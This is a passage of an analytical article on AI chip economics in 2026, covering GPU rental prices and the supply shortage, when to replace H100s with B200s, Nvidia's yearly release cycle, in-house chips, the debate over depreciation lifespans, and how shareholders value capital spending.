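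Indexes with similar names can also measure different markets. SemiAnalysis' composite, which gives large cloud companies more weight than neoclouds, was $2.81 in December 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The midpoint of the one-year range rose by more than a third over the same period, so the composite alone would not have shown the start of the shortage. Silicon Data's (2025) daily H100 index, which appears on Bloomberg terminals, uses 3.5 million prices from various rental platforms, adjusted for differences between H100 systems. Comparing an index with its own past is therefore much safer than comparing it with another index.

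### What held back supply

Higher rents would normally bring more chips to market quickly, but rising server prices slowed the response. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four to five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new machines because they no longer expected to earn enough from them, which left fewer chips to rent.

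TSMC also had too little capacity on its most advanced production lines. In addition to the processor, an accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it and advanced packaging to join the two. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips.

Finished chips then need a building with power and cooling. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that 8.9 GW of data-centre capacity opened worldwide in 2025, against demand for 21.1 GW (ANI, *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW*, 2026). Jefferies blames shortages of construction workers, cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators. The cumulative shortfall since 2021 reached 20.4 GW, about 60% of which arose in 2025.

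Jefferies' figure for demand is less certain than its figure for supply. Rival developers may again be counting the same customers, and the bank's forecasts of power demand assume that chip makers will sell as many chips as expected. Jefferies also warns that chip production could outpace the construction of data centres to house the chips. Memory or packaging would then no longer limit supply, and owners of surplus chips would earn nothing from them until they found data-centre space.

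By autumn, providers were selling capacity they had not yet built. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business said its capacity was sold out into 2028. Nebius's managers said they could sell all of their 2027 capacity immediately on the terms of their latest contracts. Both companies benefit from making these claims, but the prices customers were paying support them.

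### How high rents push rents higher

When supply can hardly grow, rent has to rise until some customers give up. How far depends on the price elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which customers cut their use when the rent goes up by 1%:

rise in rent ≈ shortage ÷ elasticity

If customers want 10% more GPU-hours than exist and the elasticity is 0.25, rents have to rise by about 40%. SemiAnalysis thinks demand responds little to price for now, because it believes AI tools return five to ten times what they cost.

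Higher rents also make chips worth more to a cloud company:

highest price worth paying = (rent − running cost per hour) × hours sold per year ÷ capital recovery factor

In the original example, a company that pays $50,000 for an accelerator breaks even at a rent of $2.61 an hour. If it expects $4 for five years, it can pay up to $87,000. If it expects $4 for only three years, it can still pay $57,000. It therefore orders more chips and outbids others for them. Server makers can then charge more, so the next buyer needs a higher rent to break even.

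Customers make the shortage worse by trying to secure their own supply. SemiAnalysis found that companies with on-demand chips were refusing to give them up despite price increases. Smaller AI developers were seeking contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance. Suppose providers have 100,000 chips and rent 20,000 of them short-term. If customers move half of those onto long contracts, everyone else has to compete for the remaining 10,000, and short-term rents jump even though the total number of chips has not changed.

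Rents this high attract new money and new providers, such as SpaceX. In August, Nebius sold $5.75 billion of convertible notes (debt that investors can exchange for shares) to pay for expansion. CFi.CN reported in December that a cloud company could recover the price of a B200 in about nine months. In the example, renting out the $50,000 accelerator at $8.92 an hour recovers its price in about ten months. A company that collects such a rent for a year faces little risk if rents later fall, but chips it orders now may not start earning until after rents begin to fall.

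Token prices limit how far rents can go. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during the year. For a company that rents chips and sells tokens,

tokens needed per GPU-hour = rent per hour ÷ price per token

If the company rents a B200 for $6.38 an hour, the price in September, and charges $2 per million tokens, it needs to sell 3.2 million tokens an hour to cover the rent. If the rent is $8.92 and the token price is $1.50, it needs to sell 5.9 million. Better software can close part of that gap. If that is not enough, the company has to raise its prices or rent fewer chips. The five- to tenfold return that SemiAnalysis estimates does not remove this limit, because it goes to the people who use AI tools, and competition may stop developers from charging for much of it.

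### How the loop would run in reverse

A glut would probably start with customers renting out reserved hours they did not need, just as demand weakened. Providers with idle chips would cut prices. Other customers would see rents falling and put off long contracts, so more chips would return to the short-term market as old contracts ended.

New orders would then stop. In the example, a company stops buying chips once it expects less than $2.61 an hour over five years. But it would keep running the chips it already owns at any rent above the cost of electricity and other expenses it could avoid by switching them off. Chips that cloud companies ordered during the shortage would also keep arriving for a year or more. Rents could therefore fall well below the full cost of a new chip and stay there until demand caught up. Providers with short contracts benefited first from the 2026 rise and would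 also be the first hurt by a fall.

Some of this had begun by late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers. Parekh reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. New American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free more capacity for other customers.

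The price data did not yet show a general fall. SpaceX's new rent was close to the implied price of a B300, so the company may have been charging too much before. In the week to 28 November, the B300's implied price fell 5.7%, possibly because traders expected more supply, while the implied prices of the H100, H200 and B200 rose. CFi.CN reported on 4 December that on-demand rents had dipped once, after the change in regulation, and that the wider short-term market was steady. It also noted slower growth in token use, which would lower rents more than a few start-ups offloading servers.

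## When a newer chip is worth buying and an older one worth retiring

A cloud company that buys new chips can keep its old ones running or remove them to make room. If it keeps them, its total compute grows by the full capacity of the new chips, but if it removes them, it gains only the difference between the new chips' capacity and the old chips' capacity.

### The replacement rule

Let R be a chip's yearly revenue, O its yearly running cost and K the yearly cost of buying it, including interest. An old chip's purchase price is already spent, so K matters only for new chips. If a site has power and space to spare, the owner should keep an old chip as long as

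R_old > O_old

and should add new ones whenever R_new − O_new − K_new is above zero. A better chip on the market does not change the first test, unless it lowers what customers will pay for the old one.

When a site has no spare power, a new chip has to take the power that an old one is using. The owner should then replace old chips when, per megawatt per year,

R_new − O_new − K_new > R_old − O_old

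Any money the owner gets for the old chips, or earns from them at another site, is a further reason to replace them.

### H100s against B200s

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but servers, networking and cooling need power too. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* lists output per chip and per megawatt, which together imply 1.37 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.71 for each B200. This is the power a site must set aside, which can be more than the chips draw, according to SemiAnalysis' *Benchmark metrics*. One megawatt therefore supports about 730 H100s or 585 B200s.

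The table uses early September 2026 rents of $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200. The other assumptions come from the earlier cost example, in which each B200 costs $50,000 and earns rent for five years.

| Per megawatt per year ($ million) | Keep H100s | Install B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| Running cost (O) | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Cost of new chips (K) | – | 7.7 |
| Left over | 13.2 | 16.9 |

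An owner with no spare power gains $3.7 million a year per megawatt by replacing H100s with B200s. If B200 rents don't change, replacement pays at any H100 rent below about $4 an hour. An owner with a spare megawatt does better to fill it with B200s and keep the H100s, which leaves $30.1 million from the two megawatts. In that case, the H100s are worth keeping until their rent falls below about 71 cents an hour.

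The gain from replacement can easily disappear. If the owner expects a B200 to earn rent for only three years, K rises to $11.8 million and keeping the H100s is slightly better. A swap that left the owner without the H100s for three months would cost $3.3 million, nearly a year's gain. An older building may also be unable to power or cool the new equipment. TechRadar's *Megawatt-class AI server racks may well become the norm before 2030* puts a current Blackwell rack at 120 kilowatts and a planned rack of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips at up to 600.

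The B200's lead over the H100 is also much smaller in rent than in benchmarks. When SemiAnalysis tested both chips on DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model, at 45 tokens a second per user, a megawatt of B200s produced 5.6 times as many tokens as a megawatt of H100s. But a megawatt of B200s earns only 1.65 times as much rent, partly because many customers run other models, on which the newer chips have a smaller lead.

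The costs below come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. The GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72 are each a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that work as one system.

| Model | Tokens per second per user | Older system ($ per million tokens) | Newer system ($ per million tokens) |
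|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | H100: 2.18 | GB200: 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 | 91 | H100: 0.42 | GB200: 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72 | B200: 0.059 | GB300: 0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 | B200: 0.082 | GB300: 0.098 |

The newer system's advantage ranges from none to twentyfold. The largest ratios need some caution, because some systems use one group of chips to read requests and another to write answers, and SemiAnalysis warns that its figures for those systems count only one of the two groups.

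### Why Nvidia releases new chips every year

Nvidia launched the Hopper-generation H100 in 2022, two years after the A100, and Blackwell in 2024. It then moved to a yearly cycle, with Blackwell Ultra planned for 2025, Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. According to VentureBeat, Jensen Huang said this "annual rhythm of roadmaps" would let customers plan their data centres.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons to release chips faster. Its chips work for years, so a customer with full data centres has no need to buy more unless the new ones earn enough to justify replacing the old. Faster releases also give rivals less time to catch up. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the Rubin system as Nvidia's answer to rack-scale machines from Amazon, Google and the chip maker AMD.

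At Nvidia's conference in March 2025, Huang said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (Lockwood, 2025, *GTC 2025 recap*). Lockwood understood him to mean that a megawatt of Hopper chips could bring in over $500 million a year and a megawatt of Blackwell chips well over $2.5 billion. Lockwood thought the arithmetic did not add up, though the comparison between the two chips was still clear. OpenAI earned about $10 million per megawatt in 2025, a fiftieth of the Hopper figure.

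NBC Miami's *Nvidia's Huang says faster chips are the best way* (2025) reports Huang's claim that faster chips would remove customers' doubts about whether AI chips would pay for themselves. The largest customers were already switching to newer chips. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) gives Huang's figures for the four biggest cloud companies, which bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and 1.8 million of the newer Blackwell packages, each containing two chips, in the first months of 2025.

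Claims for new chips usually rest on the most favourable comparison. In July 2026 CoreWeave reported that a Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, found that the GB200 results dated from 2025 and used year-old software. Compared with a GB300 rack running current software, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at around 200.

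Rubin also costs more to own, at $3.57 per GPU-hour compared with $1.84 for the GB200, so its tokens were only about a third cheaper at speeds up to 100 tokens a second. Owners of Blackwell chips got a year of software improvements without buying anything, which is a reason to keep chips longer. Rubin's software should improve too, and CoreWeave had tested only a pre-production rack.

In August, Nvidia claimed that Rubin had up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent work, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review the result, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. The long-run trend is slower. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that Nvidia's chips doubled in speed every 1.44 or 1.69 years, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That is a gain of 50% to 60% a year for a single chip, before any improvements from software or linking chips together.

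By August 2026 Huang was defending older chips. Webull's *Nvidia Wants Customers to Buy New AI Chips* quotes a post in which he called the A100 fleet "mission-capable from 2020 through 2029". Nvidia needs buyers to believe that new chips are much better and that they will hold their value, because a chip's expected life affects what buyers will pay.

### Buyers that design their own chips

Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% means it charges about four times what its products cost to make. A large buyer can avoid some of that markup by designing its own chip, as long as it uses enough of them. If a design cost $2 billion and saved $10,000 per chip, for example, the buyer would break even at 200,000 chips. Google and Amazon have designed their own chips for years, and OpenAI now has one called Jalapeño.

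The best outside test is of Google's TPU. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports results for an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 27.6 cents on its B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Ironwood had lower throughput than Nvidia's chips at most per-user speeds, and its advantage came mainly from a lower cost per hour.

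Ironwood did less well in other settings. It has no built-in support for four-bit arithmetic, a less precise method that speeds up Nvidia's chips but lowers quality somewhat. Nvidia's GB300 racks also produced about 30% more output per dollar at moderate response times, although Google had not finished the software for that kind of serving. Even so, Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood chips, about 400,000 of them bought outright and the rest rented.

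There is less public evidence about Amazon's Trainium. SemiAnalysis lists hourly ownership costs for Nvidia and AMD chips but not for Trainium. Ibarra and colleagues note that Blackwell chips take several times as long as TPUs or Trainium to start exchanging data with each other.

OpenAI published the first results for its own chip, Jalapeño, in August. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that it had higher peak throughput per kilowatt and shorter delays than the commercial systems in the comparison. The main test used GPT-OSS 120B, an older OpenAI model, and Friar gave no cost per token. OpenAI still buys from Nvidia, AMD and others, and Friar says that having a choice of suppliers helps it "maintain pricing discipline". Having its own chip can therefore also save OpenAI money on Nvidia's chips.

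Lower chip prices make it more attractive both to add new chips and to replace old ones. If the B200s in the worked example cost a third less, the yearly gain from replacing H100s would rise from $3.7 million to $6.3 million per megawatt.

### What happened to the older chips

Owners moved many of their older chips to less demanding work. Training a leading model needs thousands of fast chips working together, but an older chip can still answer requests for a smaller model or run a company's internal jobs. SiliconANGLE argues that reusing chips this way can extend their life to about six years. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* quotes a similar argument about batch work, such as processing a large set of documents overnight, where nobody is waiting for each answer. An A100 can do that work cheaply because its owner has already paid for it.

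During the 2026 shortage, older chips stayed busy. CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that the company was largely sold out of earlier Nvidia generations and had signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, said that older chips rented for at least as much as they had "years ago". Nitin Agrawal, its finance chief, compared prices only with those of about a year earlier, and his comparison fits the published H100 rents better. Agrawal also said that contracts up for renewal covered a very limited part of CoreWeave's chips, so the A100 deal may not be typical.

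Other owners and sellers also report that old chips are still in use. Amin Vahdat of Google said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used, in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same of A100s shipped six years earlier, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. All of them benefit if investors believe that chips last. A fully used chip may also earn very little, so the rents are better evidence than the utilisation figures.

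### Is the economic life two to three years?

Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports that by Brightman's figures an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Newer chips produce far more per watt, and companies short of power need those gains. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years.

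Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Brightman counts a chip as finished when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. Under the replacement rule, an owner with spare power ignores the purchase price and keeps the chip running. A chip that is a poor investment after three years can therefore still be worth using after six.

Rents in 2026 give no evidence that H100s lose money in their fourth year, which had just ended for the earliest ones. At $2.40 an hour and 80% utilisation, an H100 earned about $16,800 a year, against running costs of roughly $5,000 in the worked example. The difference of nearly $12,000 would cover most of a year's payments on a $50,000 accelerator, and H100s cost less than that.

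Brightman's case would be stronger without a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* explains that a company's chips become less profitable when competitors upgrade and can offer faster, cheaper services. SemiAnalysis estimated the full cost of running DeepSeek R1 on a B200, including the purchase of the chip, at 9 cents per million tokens. The H100 in the worked example costs about 21 cents per million tokens just to run. If there were enough B200s to serve everyone who wanted that model, competition could push the price below the cost of running an H100. In 2026 there were not enough, so H100s kept their customers.

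There is less evidence that the chips physically wear out in this time. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an estimate of one to three years from an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, which is hard to reconcile with A100s that are still in use after six. Replacing chips early would also save electricity. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites research that recommends new GPUs every two years, because their energy efficiency for inference doubles every three. But electricity was only $0.7 million of the $10.8 million yearly cost of the B200s in the table.

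### When faster releases add to demand

Tully also reports Brightman's view that only about a third of the hyperscalers' spending goes on expansion and the rest replaces old equipment. The replacement share depends on how fast spending grows. If companies replace everything after L years, and spending grows at a yearly rate g, then

replacement share = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^L

| Growth in spending per year | Replaced after three years | Replaced after five years |
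|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

With chips that last three years, replacement would take two thirds of spending if spending grew by only about 14% a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta increased their spending by about 64% in 2025 and plan to increase it by more than 75% in 2026, so most of it must be for expansion. This calculation overstates replacement's share, because a dollar buys more computing than it did three years ago.

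Replacement will matter more once growth slows. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that a permanent rise in demand for compute means lasting replacement investment. It also argues that short hardware lives do little harm, because a new data centre's revenue usually exceeds its cost within a few quarters. That quick payback is consistent with the short-term rents of late 2026 but not with the cheapest five-year contracts.

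Faster chip releases add the most compute when customers want more than the industry can supply and builders can find power for new sites, because owners then install the new chips and keep the old ones. Where power is the limit, faster releases increase chip sales and the number of tokens each site can produce, but not the electricity it uses. If customers wanted no more tokens than before, owners would only be replacing capacity. If B200s do 5.6 times as much work per megawatt as H100s, 0.18 megawatts of B200s could replace a megawatt of H100s.

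Yearly chip releases can also lead companies to delay purchases. At September 2026 rents, a company with a spare megawatt that waited a year for the next chip would have given up about $16.9 million. If B200 rents fell to about $2.60 an hour, a megawatt of new B200s would only cover its cost, and the company would lose nothing by waiting for a better chip.

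## How long chips are assumed to last, and what that does to profits

A cloud company pays for a chip up front but deducts the cost from profit over the chip's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. The yearly deduction is called depreciation. Each company estimates useful life itself, and a longer estimate lowers the yearly deduction for the same chip.

### One price, three costs

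Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

yearly depreciation = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ useful life

The table shows what happens if the resale value is zero. The last two columns use the $50,000 accelerator from the earlier cost example, with 80% utilisation and running costs of 73 cents per hour sold.

| Useful life | Yearly charge on $100 billion of equipment ($ billion) | Depreciation per GPU-hour ($) | Reported profit per hour at a rent of $3 ($) |
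|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 16.7 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| Five years | 20.0 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Three years | 33.3 | 2.38 | −0.11 |

The owner has paid the same cash in every row, but it reports a 36% profit margin if the chips are assumed to last six years and a small loss if they are assumed to last three.

Resale value can narrow this gap, as Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. A company that plans to sell $100 billion of equipment for half its price after three years charges $16.7 billion a year in depreciation, the same as a company that plans to use it for six years until it is worthless.

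### Why a surge in spending reaches profits late

Depreciation starts only when equipment goes into service. Amazon had $71.7 billion of unfinished assets at the end of 2025, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier, and these had not yet reduced its profits (Amazon, 2026). Andy Jassy told Amazon's shareholders that its cloud business typically pays for land, buildings and chips six to 24 months before it starts billing customers.

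Suppose a company's yearly spending on equipment rises from $50 billion to $200 billion and stays there, and each year's machines go into use the following year. The yearly depreciation charge then takes years to build up.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Depreciation, six-year life ($ billion) | Depreciation, three-year life ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 17 |
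| 3 | 200 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 58 | 117 |
| 6 | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| 9 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If chips are assumed to last six years, the company spends eight times as much in year 3 as it deducts from profit as depreciation. Depreciation keeps rising until year 9, although spending stops growing in year 3. Both assumed lifespans eventually give the same yearly depreciation, so assuming a longer one raises reported profit most while spending is growing quickly, as it is now.

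Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows the early part of this pattern. Its depreciation rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Depreciation grew from 11% of AWS's sales to 19%, but the operating margin stayed at about 38% because other costs fell from 51% of sales to 43%.

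### How the large buyers changed their estimates

In 2020 the largest cloud companies typically expected a server to last three or four years, and they now expect five or six. The table lists the main changes. Amazon's figures since 2022 come from its filings, and those for Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle come from DSHR's Blog (2025). The date of Amazon's 2020 change comes from SiliconANGLE, and CoreWeave's change comes from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026).

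| Start of change | Company | Useful life | Effect on that year's depreciation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Amazon | Servers: three to four years | – |
| 2022 | Amazon | Servers: four to five years; networking: five to six | −3.6 |
| 2022 | Microsoft | Four to six years | – |
| 2023 | Alphabet | Four to six years | – |
| 2023 | CoreWeave | Five to six years | −0.02 (total expenses) |
| 2024 | Amazon | Servers: five to six years | −3.2 |
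| 2024 | Oracle | Five to six years | – |
| 2025 | Amazon | Some servers and networking: six to five years | +1.4 |
| 2025 | Meta | Most servers and networking: five to five and a half years | −2.9 |

Amazon's 2024 extension of the assumed life of its servers added about two percentage points to AWS's operating margin, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 4Q'24 Update*. A year later Amazon partly reversed the extension because AI technology was advancing faster. *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, part of Amazon's 2024 accounts, also reports about $920 million of charges in the last quarter of that year for equipment the company had decided to retire early. Amazon expected these retirements to cost another $600 million in 2025.

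Amazon first estimated that the shorter life would lower 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, but that estimate covered only equipment it already owned. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* put the extra depreciation at $1.4 billion and the reduction in net income at $1.0 billion, including the effect on equipment bought during the year. At the same time, Amazon extended the life of its heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen, a change it expected to add $0.9 billion to operating income.

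Meta instead lengthened its estimate of server life in the same month, which raised its 2025 net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

Sean's October 2026 comparison of the latest annual reports from Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave lists no further change in how long the companies assume chips last. Microsoft's report runs to June 2026, but Amazon's, Meta's and Alphabet's cover 2025, so they might not show a change made in 2026.

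### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He believes AI hardware has an economic life of two to three years and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

Burry's estimate is plausible in size if he is right about how long the hardware lasts. Suppose that half of the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta goes on servers, and that each year's servers start work the following January. Cutting their assumed life from six years to three would add about $34 billion a year to depreciation for servers bought in 2025, and $61 billion a year for those bought in 2026. The added depreciation would total about $224 billion by the end of 2028, not counting anything bought in 2027.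 Burry made the estimate before the companies announced their 2026 budgets, so the same reasoning would now give a larger figure.

Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, made a similar argument about Meta in July 2025. He thought most of Meta's profits would be materially overstated if its AI chips lasted only two to three years.

AWS's accounts suggest that a cloud company could stay profitable even if its servers lasted half as long as assumed. If all of AWS's depreciation in the first quarter of 2026 were for servers with a six-year life, using a three-year life from the start would at most have doubled it. AWS's operating margin would then have been 18% instead of 38%. The real effect would be smaller, because part of the depreciation is for buildings, which last much longer.

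Burry's case is strongest where power is scarce. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that an old chip has almost no resale value once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. H100s had not reached that point during the 2026 shortage.

Prices of used chips are harder to interpret. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) cites a report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. After three years, a company that assumes a six-year life has half of the original cost on its books, and one that assumes a five-year life has 40%. The resale price therefore suggests that the chips' book value is too high only if it is well below half.

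### Replies from the industry and from accountants

Nvidia replied that its customers assume lives of four to six years because they have found that the chips last that long. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Software has made Blackwell chips more productive, but an old chip can improve this way and still lose customers to newer ones.

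In *Depreciation of GPUs* (2025), Olga Usvyatsky, who writes about company accounts, rejects the accusation of fraud. She explains that American accounting rules treat an asset's useful life as the company's own estimate, which the company should change as evidence comes in, and that an auditor has to approve the change. To call the old figure an error, a critic would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or that the company broke the rules.

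Usvyatsky makes a narrower criticism, that the companies extended their estimates of server life when ordinary processors (CPUs) did most of the work in many of their data centres, and did not revisit those estimates as GPUs took over. In December 2025 Usvyatsky expected companies that assumed six years for GPUs to follow Amazon and shorten the estimate, but none had done so in Sean's comparison ten months later.

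Cooper, writing in September 2026, also finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Amazon and Meta can assume different lifespans for similar machines because they may plan to replace them at different times. Managers also have a reason to be realistic, because an estimate that is too long leads to higher depreciation later or a loss when the company retires equipment early, and they have to explain either one to investors. However, companies often leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they publish. The correction can also be slow, and a company may have bought several more years' worth of chips before it comes.

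### What the accounting rules leave out

Cooper puts more blame on the accounting rules. International rules, unlike American ones, require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over that part's own life, as an airline might do with an aircraft's body and engines. Suppose a $100 billion system contains $70 billion of chips that last four years and $30 billion of other equipment that lasts ten. Depreciating the two separately gives an expense of $20.5 billion a year at first. Using a single average life of 5.8 years gives $17.2 billion, so early profits look higher.

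Cooper's other concern is that a new estimate applies only to future years. A $100 billion fleet that is three years into a five-year life has $40 billion of its cost still to charge. If the company extends the life to six years, it spreads that $40 billion over three years instead of two, and the yearly charge falls from $20 billion to $13.3 billion. That is less than the $16.7 billion a year it would have charged if it had assumed six years from the beginning. The same rule can raise the charge sharply when a company shortens the life. A company three years into a six-year life that decides its fleet will last only one more year has to charge the remaining $50 billion in that year.

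The straight-line method is a convention, and American rules also allow larger charges in the early years, which may fit assets that lose value quickly at first. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares AI servers with a Toyota Camry, which loses 20% of its value in its first year and then loses value more gradually. If a company with $100 billion of equipment charged a third of the remaining cost each year, it would charge $33.3 billion in the first year, the same as with a three-year straight-line schedule, and $22.2 billion in the second.

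### Rajgopal's three questions

Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, thinks people in the debate mix up three questions: whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, how much they have to spend just to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than the cost of the capital. Even if chips still work after six years, that does not answer any of these questions.

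Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reconstructed Meta's fleet from public data to find out how much an outsider can learn, and published the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Rajgopal chose Meta because it does not rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to read, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals. But the choice also makes the fleet's value harder to check, because used-chip prices are only a rough guide for a company that never sells its chips, and outsiders cannot see how much the chips earn inside Meta's advertising business. Rajgopal therefore wants companies to publish enough information for investors to test each question separately.

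To measure the spending a company needs just to keep up, Rajgopal uses an idea from the investor Warren Buffett:

owner earnings = reported profit + depreciation − spending needed to keep the company's position

If a company reports a $10 billion profit after $16.7 billion of depreciation, but has to spend $25 billion a year to keep its competitive position, its owners have really earned only $1.7 billion.

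How much a company must spend to keep its position depends on whether "position" means its capacity or its market share. Chips do more work per dollar each year, so a company that only wants to keep the same capacity may be able to spend less than its depreciation. A company that wants to keep its market share has to match its rivals' expansion, which can cost far more. Fortune (2026) reported Chris Brightman's view that most of the hyperscalers' spending is maintenance. That does not fit the growth of their budgets if maintenance means keeping the same capacity, but it could be true if it means keeping up with one another.

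A company can also depreciate its chips correctly and still make a bad investment. Suppose it pays $100 billion for chips that last six years, as it assumed, and earn $20 billion a year after running costs. After depreciation, it reports a profit of $3.3 billion every year. But if investors want a 10% return, the chips have to earn $23 billion a year, and the $20 billion a year they do earn is worth only about $87 billion on the day of purchase.

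Under American accounting rules, the company would not have to write down the equipment, because the test compares its cost on the books ($100 billion) with the total cash it will bring in ($120 billion), without discounting later cash. The company would report six years of profits on an investment that left its owners $13 billion worse off after discounting.

### Do longer lives lead to more buying?

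IP Carrier's *When Depreciation Becomes a Business Model Issue* (2025) argues that assuming a longer life for chips effectively lowers the hurdle rate, the return a project must promise before a company approves it. If the accelerator in the first table rents for $3 an hour, a manager who has to show an accounting profit would buy it with an assumed life of six years, but not three.

Assuming that chips last longer could also raise a company's share price, which would let it raise money for chips more cheaply. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* gives the example of a company with $10 of revenue and $2 of depreciation, which investors value at five times its profit, or $40. If the correct depreciation is $3, the same multiple gives $35. But investors can question reported profits, and worries about depreciation were one reason that AI shares lost momentum in late 2025, according to Fortune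 (2025).

A company that judges a chip purchase by the cash it will pay and receive should reach the same decision whatever lifespan its accountants assume, because changing that estimate does not change how long the chip earns rent.

Amazon's behaviour fits this view. In 2025 it shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment, yet the original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose 52%, from $113 billion to $172 billion, and it plans the largest 2026 budget of the four biggest spenders. Meta lengthened its estimate and also raised its spending. This is a weak test because the accounting changes were small. Amazon's extra depreciation was less than 1% of its planned 2026 spending, and Meta's depreciation saving was about 2% of its own planned spending.

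Longer assumed lives probably do more to sustain a boom than to start one. Because depreciation spreads the cost of chips over later years, a company can order several more years of chips before the full cost of the earlier ones reduces its profits, and shareholders have less reason to object in the meantime. A fall in rents or customer demand would still reduce the company's revenue at once, while its depreciation was still rising.

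## What shareholders reward and how much revenue the spending needs

Depreciation spreads the cost of new chips over several years, but free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, shows shareholders the payments as they happen. In October 2025 Alphabet raised its spending plan and its shares rose. A year later its cloud business was growing three times as fast, but its free cash flow was negative and its shares fell by almost 13% in a day.

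### Why a high share price encourages spending

People buy shares for the cash they expect the company to produce in future. If that cash grows at a steady rate forever,

company value = next year's free cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The table assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year.

| Free cash flow next year ($ billion) | Expected growth per year | Company value ($ billion) |
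|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 1,667 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,429 |
| 50 | 7% | 1,667 |
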